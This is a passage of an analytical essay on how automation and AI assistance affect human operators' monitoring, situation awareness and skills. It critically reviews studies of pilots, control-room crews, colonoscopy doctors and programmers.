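After the groups swapped, the students who had just taken control still detected changes better than those who had controlled the system by hand for three days earlier that week and now only watched. The watchers are the closest the experiment comes to Bainbridge's skilled operator. Their practice was recent, so disuse can't explain much of the difference.

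Students who had practised steering by hand monitored better than those who had never steered, which supports Bainbridge's worry that early automated plants were relying on former manual operators. Practice at monitoring gave people who later took control only a small advantage on the first day, and it had disappeared by the second.

Kessel and Wickens thought the controllers had an advantage because they felt the change through their hands. They tested this by removing the joystick's resistance, and detection did not get worse, according to *Is Something Wrong?*, Gawron's (2019) review of failure-detection research. Controllers also know what they have just told the cursor to do and can test a suspicion by moving the stick and watching what happens, which could explain their advantage.

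In 1977, Ephrath and Curry found the opposite when they had 15 professional pilots land a flight simulator with no visibility. Some flew entirely by hand, some left everything to the autopilot, and some controlled only the aircraft's pitch or only its sideways position. Gawron reports that the pilots took longer to detect failures in whatever they were controlling by hand, and that these were the only failures they missed altogether.

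William Rouse suggested in 1981 that both results could be true because controlling a system helps a person detect a failure only if the work provides useful cues and leaves enough attention to use them. Otherwise, it just adds to the workload. Landing an aircraft blind is much harder than following a target on a screen, and even in Kessel and Wickens's experiment, a second tracking task hurt the controllers' detection more than the monitors'. In the refinery, an operator who runs one difficult valve by hand may know that valve well but lose track of the rest of the column.

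Partial automation could be better than either full automation or none. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, had 12 professional pilots perform tracking, monitoring and weapon-aiming tasks in a simulator. They responded faster on the monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation.

### Passive processing

Detecting a change in a cursor doesn't require much understanding. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris studied people who had to make decisions after their automation failed. People navigated a car with the help of an expert system (a program that reasons from stored rules), which helped choose the route. At the lowest of five levels of automation, people made all the decisions themselves. At the levels above that, the program recommended a choice, acted if the person agreed, acted unless the person objected, or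 acted alone.

People who had lower situation awareness before the automation failed took longer to decide afterward, and full automation led to the lowest awareness and the slowest decisions. People who had used the automation could report the basic facts about as well as those who had worked by hand, but they understood less of what the facts meant.

Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including poor vigilance, complacency and changes in the feedback people received. They concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people read the information without having to use it. Their evidence doesn't establish that low awareness caused the slow decisions, since automation could have caused both separately. The loss they found was also in the speed of decisions rather than their quality. Still, an operator who sees every reading but needs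 a minute to understand them closely resembles the one Bainbridge described.

In 2000, Kerstholt and Passenier found something similar when they gave 30 maritime students one of two programs for diagnosing faults in a ship's systems. Both programs gave the same advice, but one required the student to enter the relevant readings and the other made the diagnosis by itself. Gawron reports that students took more incorrect actions with the fully automatic program. When the experimenters removed both programs, the students who had entered readings approached problems in a more structured way. Entering the readings seems to have made them think about the fault.

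### Does more automation make failures worse?

The experiments so far mostly suggest that some automation can leave people less prepared for its failure. Designers also need to know whether each further step of automation makes this worse, and whether some steps are worse than others. To find out, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey in 2014 combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They expected more automation to improve performance while the automation worked and worsen it when the automation failed. They called this the *lumberjack effect*, because a taller tree falls harder.

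Most of the experiments were published without effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues used rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked manual work 0 and the automated conditions from 1 upwards. A condition counted as more automated if the machine did more at the same stage or took over a later stage. They then ranked the same conditions by how well people performed, treating two conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant.

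*Kendall's tau* measures how well two such rankings agree. Take every possible pair of conditions, and count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (*C*) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (*D*). If there are no ties,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (total number of pairs)

Suppose an experiment has four degrees of automation, which makes six pairs. If performance improves with automation in five pairs and worsens in one, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about +0.67. Perfect agreement gives +1 and a perfectly reversed order gives −1. (With ties, the denominator is smaller.)

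Tau measures how consistent the order is but not how much performance changed. An experiment where recovery slows from 10 seconds to 11 can score −1, the same as one where it slows from 10 seconds to 60. An experiment with too few people to detect a real effect scores 0. With two conditions, the score can only be +1, 0 or −1.

Onnasch and colleagues averaged the taus for each kind of measurement and tested whether the average differed from zero:

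| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Experiments in the predicted direction / about zero / opposite | Published one-tailed *p* | Two-tailed *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 / 3 / 1 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Performance after return to manual control | 9 | −0.34 | 5 / 3 / 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 / 4 / 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Here *p* is the probability of getting an average at least this far from zero if degree of automation made no difference. Onnasch and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the direction they predicted. A two-tailed test counts differences in both directions, which doubles *p*, as shown in the last column. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the benefit of automation in routine work is significant on either test, but both of its drawbacks are not significant on the two-tailed test.

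A one-tailed test is reasonable if an effect in the other direction would be of no interest. It is hard to argue that this is true of situation awareness, which improved with more automation in two of the 11 experiments. A person who no longer has to do the calculations may have more time to observe what is going on around them.

Onnasch and colleagues' measure of situation awareness also combined direct tests of what people knew with errors such as following wrong advice. Those errors may come from complacency or automation bias in someone who could have described the situation correctly. The return-to-manual figure is easier to interpret because the automation had stopped completely and people had to do the task by hand. Endsley and Kiris's experiment is one of the clearest in the set, with a tau of −0.84 for both measures.

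The overall pattern fits the lumberjack effect, but five experiments out of nine are not much evidence for a general law. Onnasch and colleagues were more confident. They wrote that the results "fairly conclusively" confirmed the effect, although they were cautious about situation awareness.

### From analysing to choosing

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for a point at which the harms rise sharply, and thought they had found it between automation that analyses information and automation that selects an action. In the refinery, a program that displays "the column is flooding" only analyses information, while one that displays "cut the steam by a tenth" selects an action. An operator who gets only the diagnosis still has to think about what each valve would do.

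Six of the 18 experiments compared conditions on either side of the boundary. In these six, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after return to manual control, compared with −0.34 for the latter in the full set. The researchers recommended that designers worried about recovery keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. They rejected the popular advice that a medium degree of automation is best, because each step up seemed to add some risk.

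The −0.90 is large, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a return to manual control, and both came from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin. Onnasch and colleagues also looked for the boundary after seeing the results, along with other factors such as the participants' experience and the number of tasks they did at once. When researchers try several ways of dividing a small set of experiments, one is fairly likely to produce a large difference by chance.

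Endsley and David Kaber found a different boundary in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experiment in which 30 people controlled a simulated process at various levels of automation. People recovered less well from a failure when the computer had been carrying out the actions. When the computer selected the actions, they had lower workload and higher situation awareness. A designer who relied on this experiment would have the computer choose the actions and the operator carry them out, which is nearly the reverse of a system that gives the operator a diagnosis and lets her choose.

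There may be a real boundary, and the explanation is plausible, since people generally remember things better when they produce them themselves. But we can still only guess where the boundary lies and whether it is in the same place for a ship and a refinery.

### Professional operators

Nearly all these participants were students who had trained for a few hours. Control room operators have trained for years, and it isn't clear in advance which way that should change the result. An expert may need only a glance to catch up on what the automation is doing, but may also have more to keep track of, because the real process is much more complicated.

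In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students, and that only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, had measured performance after a return to manual control. That study found no effect of degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning had come to doubt such models through two decades of studies in realistic control-room simulators, where the models had predicted very little.

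Their more basic objection was to ranking automation at all. They cited a report for the US aviation regulator which found that several airlines had started with a simple scale of automation levels for their pilots and later dropped it. Pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight computer on and off separately, and nobody can say whether one combination is "more" automated than another. Onnasch and colleagues had acknowledged that some combinations can't be ranked, but none of their 18 experiments included such a case, whereas a real cockpit has many.

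Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator ran test procedures either by hand or with a computerised system at one of three degrees of automation. During the scenarios, a valve in the plant failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the failure no worse, and their situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

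Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is degree of automation). Their main objection was that the study tested the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect concerns the loss of the automation itself, but in this study the automation kept working while a valve broke. An operator might well handle a broken valve better with a good assistant still running.

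This seems right, and it means that the study provides little evidence about takeovers from failed automation. But the crews in the study could still cope with broken valves while using automated procedures, which matters to anyone who runs a plant.

The critics and defenders also disagreed about what the operators knew. After each scenario, Jamieson and Skraaning had asked the operators which plant measurements were important. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The questionnaire therefore partly measured general knowledge of the plant, not only whether they had kept track of events, which is a serious gap under the definition of situation awareness used here.

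Operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports little weight because performance had not changed. Wickens and colleagues thought the reports deserved more weight because the questions dealt directly with the point in dispute. Experts can misjudge their own performance, but they may also notice, before anything goes wrong, that they have less spare capacity. A test with only a few failures could easily miss that reduction.

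The study also did not measure how well crews performed when everything worked, according to the passage that Wickens and colleagues quote. (The 2018 paper had listed a result of zero for routine performance in the same study, so it is unclear what that figure referred to.) This objection matters less than the others because a study without that measure can still test what happens after a failure, though it cannot test the whole trade-off.

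The study also had few crews. Wickens and colleagues noted that there were eight in each ordering of the conditions, and that the article did not report its chance of detecting an effect. With eight crews each working under two conditions, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than one standard deviation of the crews' differences. To have the same chance of detecting half a standard deviation, it would need about 34 crews, and a nuclear reactor usually has five or six.

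The two critics answered that a null result is still informative and that they suspect any such effect is trivial outside the laboratory. The effect could be that small, but a study this size can't distinguish a trivial effect from a moderate one.

A better test would vary the degree of automation and then make it fail, sometimes by stopping and sometimes by giving wrong instructions. It would use licensed crews, ask them for current values and predictions before the failure, and record how fast they recovered and what mistakes they made. The researchers would decide beforehand how large a loss would matter. If the results ruled out a loss of that size, the lumberjack effect would be irrelevant to this kind of work, even if it still held for students.

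Studying this takes many crews. People often miss the first failure of an automated system and do better on later ones, so each crew can supply only one really unexpected failure. Novices are much easier to recruit in large numbers, and the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has a research programme that collects data on nuclear tasks from both novices and trained operators. Running the same task with both groups could at least show whether the effect is larger in novices.

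Since 2020 the debate has shifted to what counts as a failure of automation. In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson proposed separating cases in which the automation breaks from cases in which it works as designed but something it depends on has gone wrong. The *Royal Majesty* would be in the second group, because its autopilot steered correctly by false positions. Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had studied almost only simple breakdowns. If so, the meta-analysis may describe the failures that are easiest to study in an experiment, which are not necessarily the ones that cause accidents.

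### Norman's objection

The psychologist Donald Norman argued in 1990 that the problems people blamed on automation came from poor feedback, a fault in its design. An autopilot could do a great deal without showing the crew what it was doing, and it passed problems to them only when it could no longer handle them. One of his examples was China Airlines Flight 006.

In February 1985 a Boeing 747 was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. The left engines then pushed harder than the right ones and turned the aircraft to the right. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not move the rudder in cruise. It used the other controls to hold the wings nearly level, and took up more and more of their available movement. Meanwhile the aircraft slowed, and the crew were busy trying to restart the engine.

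The captain then disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose. With nobody making the corrections, the aircraft rolled over to the right and dived into cloud. It fell about 30,000 feet before he regained control. All 274 people on board survived, two of them with serious injuries.

The pilots still knew how to fly with a failed engine, but they didn't know how much the autopilot had been correcting, because its successful corrections had hidden the problem. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can do this. Norman asked readers to imagine that the captain had handed the controls to a copilot instead. A competent copilot would have mentioned that the aircraft kept pulling to the right, and mentioned it again as the pull got stronger. The captain would have been just as much out of the loop, since he was not flying in either case, but he would have known what the aircraft was doing before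 he took over.

On this view, automation of intermediate capability causes the problem. It can replace the pilot for hours but cannot handle every fault or explain what it is doing. Designers could reduce the problem by making the automation less capable, so that people had to stay involved, but Norman preferred to make it communicate better.

There is good evidence that feedback helps pilots notice when automation fails. Gawron describes a 1968 experiment in which Vreuls and his colleagues made an autopilot either go dead or slowly steer the aircraft off course during simulated landings. Pilots missed 39 of 216 dead autopilots and 5 of 216 that drifted. A caution light reduced the number they missed. Without one, they took about 16 seconds to notice a dead autopilot and 7 to notice a drifting one. The pilots were monitoring in every case, so the difference came from what they could see.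 In a later study of 29 pilots, Beringer found that they took between 21 and 85 seconds to respond to a gentle change in pitch, and between 12 and 54 to respond to a more obvious roll.

Bainbridge would have agreed with much of this, since she had already proposed that automatic systems watch for unusual movements in the variables they control. Such monitoring would have caught the growing correction on Flight 006. She had also warned that too many flashing red lights confuse people. An autopilot that reported every correction would be intolerable on a ten-hour flight, but to make it report only the important ones, a designer would have to decide in advance which those were.

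Better feedback also requires someone to be paying attention. The 747's control wheel turned as the autopilot worked, and the instruments showed the aircraft beginning to bank. The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to watch his instruments, with overreliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Norman could reply that a turned wheel is poor feedback for someone looking at an engine gauge, and that a spoken warning would have been hard to miss.

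His objection is harder to apply to Endsley and Kiris's navigators, who could report the facts of their situation but understood it less well than people who had made the decisions themselves. Onnasch and colleagues also checked whether clearer displays had reduced the drawbacks of automation in their 18 experiments. They found no sign of it, although they had too few experiments to rule it out. An autopilot that gave more feedback would have alerted the captain of Flight 006 that the aircraft was pulling to the right, and for an experienced pilot that might have been enough. A refinery operator who learns that a valve has been closing for an hour still has to work out how that has affected the rest of the plant.

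## Skills that fade and skills never learned

Working out how a closing valve has affected the rest of a plant takes skill as well as current knowledge. Suppose two operators take over the refinery column on different nights, and both get it wrong. One ran the column by hand for twenty years but hasn't touched a valve in the last ten. The other joined after the controllers arrived and has never run it by hand. The first may have lost her ability through disuse, which is called *skill decay*, while the second never acquired it.

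People often call both problems deskilling, as Shukla, Bui and colleagues do in *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025). But the company would have to train these operators differently. People usually relearn a skill faster than they learned it the first time, so the veteran might need a few days in a simulator. Her colleague would need something closer to the years of practice she had.

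Researchers also need different evidence for each problem, because an operator who lost a skill and one who never learned it might get the same bad score if the company tested them today. To show that someone has lost a skill, a researcher has to measure their *unaided performance*, which is how well they do a task without the automation, before and after the period of disuse. To show that automation stopped people from learning, the researcher has to compare their unaided performance with that of similar people who learned without automation.

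### How fast skills fade

In 1998 Winfred Arthur and his colleagues reviewed research on skills that people had stopped using. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that skills faded faster in cognitive tasks and tasks that demanded accuracy than in physical ones.

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer had found much the same in *The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills* (1971). They trained pilots to proficiency, had them stop flying for four months, and then tested them again. Pilots who had learned to scan the instruments and handle the controls well could still do so. But they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of completed steps, picturing where the aircraft was, calculating in their heads and recognising abnormal situations.

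This is good evidence of skill loss, because the same people took the test twice and did no flying in between. It is weaker evidence about the effects of automation, which rarely leaves people with nothing to do. An airline pilot still watches the instruments while the autopilot flies, and is supposed to check the computer's navigation against a chart. If she does this, it might be enough to preserve her skills.

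### Airline pilots without their computers

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, 73% of it in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and directs it to each point in turn. The copilot, who worked for the experimenters, did what the pilot asked but never pointed out a problem.

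To test hand flying, the experimenters used three arrangements:

- The autopilot and automatic throttle flew the aircraft.
- The pilot moved the controls by hand, following a *flight director*, which works out the necessary movements and displays them. The throttle stayed automatic.
- The pilot flew by hand from the basic instruments, with no flight director, and set the thrust as well.

The pilots flew an arrival, an approach to the runway and a missed approach, in which the pilot gives up the landing and climbs away. They used the autopilot only for the arrival. The experimenters counted an error when the aircraft was more than 10 knots off its assigned speed, more than 300 feet off its altitude, or far enough off course to push the course needle to the end of its scale.

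During the arrival, pilots missed 8% of their assigned speeds with the autopilot, 23% with only the flight director and 15% with neither. They missed 2%, 10% and 10% of their altitudes. None of these differences was statistically significant, and pilots made very few errors on the approach. They did worst in the missed approach, where they missed 2 of 32 speeds in one of the hand-flying arrangements and 12 of 32 in the other. (The paper's text says they did worse with the flight director, but its table appears to show the opposite.)

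Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' hand-flying skills were rusty but mostly intact. Only two of the 16 pilots said they practised at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

Then the experimenters took away the flight management computer, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons on the ground. All 16 had trained thoroughly in this, but none still practised it. They remembered how to work the equipment, and all but one tuned the beacon correctly and all but one flew to it. Later, though, seven pilots misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six didn't fly the published heading after it, four failed to set the final approach course, and three descended too low. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart but didn't descend to it. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

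Casner and colleagues thought the pilots had stopped keeping track of where they were and what came next, which the computer normally did for them.

Lastly, the experimenters secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then caused three such failures. The pilot's own altimeter and heading indicator went wrong one at a time, while the other altimeters and heading indicators in the cockpit still worked. In the third failure, a simulated blockage made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong.

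| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to stalling |

Almost everyone noticed each failure, so poor vigilance explains little here. The pilots had more trouble deciding what to do. All 5 who didn't check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude, but so did 7 of the 11 who did check. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose but only 5 added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning no more than twice, and the rest set it off 4 to 13 times.

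Seven pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their airline's regular training, but they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggested that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. (The results are easy to misreport. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, a summary for the Flight Safety Foundation, calls the heading fault the easiest to diagnose, but it was the hardest.)

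### What the pilots' results change

Bainbridge's argument about manual skill emphasised physical control. The pilots had mostly kept this skill and did worse at navigation and diagnosis. Their results correct her emphasis but support another part of her argument, that people lose knowledge they rarely use.

The finding about pilots may also be bad news for refineries. An operator who opens a valve and waits ten minutes for the temperature to respond needs little hand-eye coordination. Bainbridge called this work in process plants a manual skill, but it is largely prediction, which is closer to what the pilots found difficult.

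But the pilots took each test only once, so nobody knows how well they would have navigated by beacon ten years earlier. There was also no comparison group of similar pilots who still used beacons at work. Some of the errors may have been ones any pilot would make.

The gap between the two kinds of skill is also smaller than the summary suggests. In our totals from the paper's figures, pilots made errors in 53 of 672 hand-flying assignments (8%) and 27 of 160 navigation tasks (17%). These totals are crude because they mix tasks of different difficulty and count small and large errors equally. When pilots missed an altitude, they were off by an average of under 1,000 feet in hand flying and more than 4,600 feet in navigation.

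The pilots had also practised hand flying more than navigation. Eleven at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their hand flying sharp, but none practised navigating with beacons. Their navigation may have been worse because they used it less, regardless of the kind of skill it is. Mengelkoch and colleagues' experiment helps separate these explanations, because its pilots went four months without practising either kind of skill.

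Later writers have read more into the study than it can support. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, credits Casner and colleagues with finding that cognitive flying skills decline by about 30% over four months, and uses that figure to calculate how often pilots should practise. At that rate, a pilot would fall below Leonidov's minimum of 80% of original skill in about two and a half months. But there is no reason to trust this estimate, because a single round of tests can't measure a rate of decline.

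Casner and colleagues also looked to the pilots' thoughts for an explanation. Every two minutes or so, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task, the flight more generally or something else. During the arrival, they were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76).

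Casner and colleagues took this as a sign that pilots keep their cognitive skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. That would fit Endsley and Kiris's finding that people who process information passively understand it less well. But with only 16 pilots, the true correlation between daydreaming and navigation errors could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The pilots who daydreamed may also have been less attentive people, who would have made more errors at any point in their careers.

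### Recent practice

If disuse causes the problem, pilots who have flown by hand recently should do better than those who haven't. Gan and Gan cite two studies of airline pilots that found this. In 2010, Ebbatson and his colleagues found that pilots' manual handling in a simulator was related to how much they had flown recently. In 2016, Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected pilots on a precision approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

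The second result is important because it separates practice from experience. A captain's practice in the last month may be a better guide to how safely she can take over from an autopilot than her 15,000 hours of flying.

It also qualifies the finding that hand flying is mostly intact. Casner and colleagues counted only deviations large enough to matter in operation, and a pilot's flying could become noticeably less precise before she strayed 300 feet. They also thought hand flying could benefit from more practice.

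Neither study assigned pilots to practise or not. Pilots who are good at flying by hand may enjoy it and do more of it, which would produce the same correlation even if nobody's skill had faded.

### Colonoscopies with and without AI

Colonoscopy allows a better test, because clinics record what doctors find in ordinary patients, and researchers can compare each doctor's results over time. The doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Her *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards. Some clinics now use AI programs that mark possible growths on the screen as the camera passes.

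*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies. Afterwards, the doctors used AI in some colonoscopies and not in others. The researchers compared the colonoscopies done without AI in the three months after the introduction with those done in the three months before it.

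*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Had the rate stayed at 28.4%, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

In a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed at the same time can look like an effect of AI. For example, the patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find. The centres assigned colonoscopies to AI or no AI by date, so doctors couldn't save the program for the most promising patients, and the researchers adjusted for other factors. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But researchers can't adjust for differences that nobody recorded, and *Augmentation or erosion?* lists changes in the mix of patients,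 seasonal variation and longer trends as possible explanations.

Workload is another possible explanation. The doctors' total rose from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382 in the later period, 734 with AI and 648 without it. Doctors who are tired or short of time may search less carefully. Gan and Gan point out that these doctors may also have put less effort into colonoscopies without AI once they had its help with the others.

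Loss of skill through disuse is one of the less likely explanations. The doctors averaged about 42 unaided colonoscopies each in the first three months and 34 in the next three, so they had hardly stopped practising. A change of habit seems more plausible. In an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, people's eyes moved over a shorter distance when an AI program was helping them look for growths. A doctor who is used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less even when no program is running. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary from February 2026, urges caution about the finding and also suggests that AI may be changing doctors' behaviour.

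A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient whether the doctor missed it out of habit or because she had lost skill, but the doctor can probably change a habit faster than she can rebuild a skill.

### After the AI goes away

A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the effect lasts. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth at least 5 mm across, a measure that doesn't need a laboratory to confirm what the growth was.

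| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no change. Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. Thirteen doctors are too few to rule out a small loss, but both intervals exclude 0.69, the estimate from the Polish study. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed unaided colonoscopies for three years after a clinic introduced AI and also found no decline. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve for other reasons over such a long period, which could hide a loss. The same applies to their own trial.

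The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it. If they paid little attention to the AI, they had less reason to change how they searched.

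A temporary decline would still matter for the human fallback. The experienced Norwegian doctors averaged 174 colonoscopies each in the last phase. If their detection rate had dropped by six points for the first 20 and then recovered, the average for the phase would have fallen by only 0.7 points, too little for the trial to detect. A doctor whose AI program breaks down is in the same position as the Polish doctors, and a recovery that takes weeks won't help her next patient.

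### Learning with the answers available

Casner and colleagues warned that their finding about hand flying assumes that pilots mastered it first. All 16 pilots in the study said they had received considerable training and practice in flying without an autopilot or flight director. If airlines cut back on this training, the next generation might have much less skill to retain. Bainbridge had the same worry about operators who had never run a plant by hand.

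In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when a machine can do the work. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Trio lets a program do several things at once, such as printing a timer while other functions run. Half the programmers, chosen at random, had an AI chat assistant that could write the complete solution on request. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

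The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it 67%, according to the account published by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. (The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points.) The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill programmers need to check a machine's work. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

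Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to see why. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, while the typical programmer with it ran into one. Some errors were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio works. Programmers had to understand Trio to fix those, so by preventing such errors, the assistant also took away chances to learn.

How people used the assistant also seems to have mattered a great deal:

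| What the programmer did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
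| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or about concepts averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI. This suggests that people can use AI and still learn. But the programmers chose how to use it, and those who asked these questions may already have been better at learning. The score of 86% comes from two people. Anthropic makes no causal claim about these patterns.

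The experiment shows that people who can hand over a task learn less from it in the following hour, but not that they become worse programmers. The quiz came straight after the tasks, and the programmers earned a flat fee, were told to work as fast as possible, and had no reason to want to know Trio the next day. Of the 52 programmers, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, though Anthropic calls the group mostly junior.

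Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, which need less human involvement than a chat assistant. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. It may also be getting harder to find a comparison group that will work without AI. In one of their trial runs, 35% of the programmers in that group used it anyway.

### Trainees and other learners

The inexperienced doctors in Norway are the nearest medical equivalent. They had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when the trial began. AI raised their detection rate by nearly eight percentage points while they used it. Pedersen and colleagues had expected them to keep some of that gain without AI, but they did not learn to detect more on their own.

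It is harder to say whether AI also stopped the trainees from learning. Their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and one might expect trainees to improve in that time with or without AI, so the lack of improvement could be a sign of harm. But Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies, and some of these doctors may already have reached that point. The trial had no group of trainees who never used AI, which would have settled the question. Three of the seven trainees also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

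Evidence from outside medicine is similarly mixed. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who asked for AI did worse once it was gone. People asked more often when asking was made cheaper. As with the programmers, people chose whether to ask, and those who found the puzzles hard probably had more reason to.

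*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The researchers had no direct record of AI use, so they looked for signs of it in users' activity. Users with stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly. This was not true of users on the team lists of two elite programming competitions. Among recent entrants who reached one of these competitions, a greater shift towards AI use was associated with better performance without AI.

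The researchers think contests that forbid AI select people who use it to support practice and screen out those who use it to avoid practising. They can't tell from their data whether AI use caused either outcome, since a user might turn to AI because she has stopped improving.

People can also learn from the machine. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support workers whose AI assistant suggested replies. When the assistant was down, workers who had used it were still faster than before they got it. They had probably learned good answers to common questions from its suggestions. An operator who watches a controller hold a temperature sees the result but not how to achieve it.

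### From these studies to the human fallback

None of these studies tested process operators, the people Bainbridge mainly wrote about. How far the results carry over depends on the skill.

Mengelkoch and colleagues showed that pilots who have learned hand-eye skills well can keep them through four months without flying. The claim that pilots keep these skills through decades of automated flying is an inference from Casner and colleagues' study of 16 pilots, who still flew by hand some of the time.

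Cognitive skills weakened within the same four months. Blaming automation for a similar loss in working pilots requires assuming that they were once better at navigating by beacon. That seems safe, since all of them had trained in it and none still practised it. The assumption is less safe for skills that pilots still use when supervising the automation, such as reading a trend on a gauge.

For visual search, one study measured a decline among doctors who were still using AI, and two studies found no lasting decline. Gan and Gan note that nobody has yet isolated the link between a change in practice and later unaided detection, or measured how long retraining takes to restore that detection ability. They propose recording what people do at work and testing them repeatedly without the automation.

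The evidence on skills never learned is the best controlled, because Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned people to use AI, but it is also the least like a real career. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that experiments repeatedly show AI raising people's immediate performance while their later unaided ability stays flat or falls, but it does not claim this proves AI is eroding learning at scale. Shen and Tamkin's programmers could have gone back to Trio a week later and learned what they had missed, whereas a trainee who has AI help with every task for five years may never have a reason to go back.

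## Taking over in an emergency

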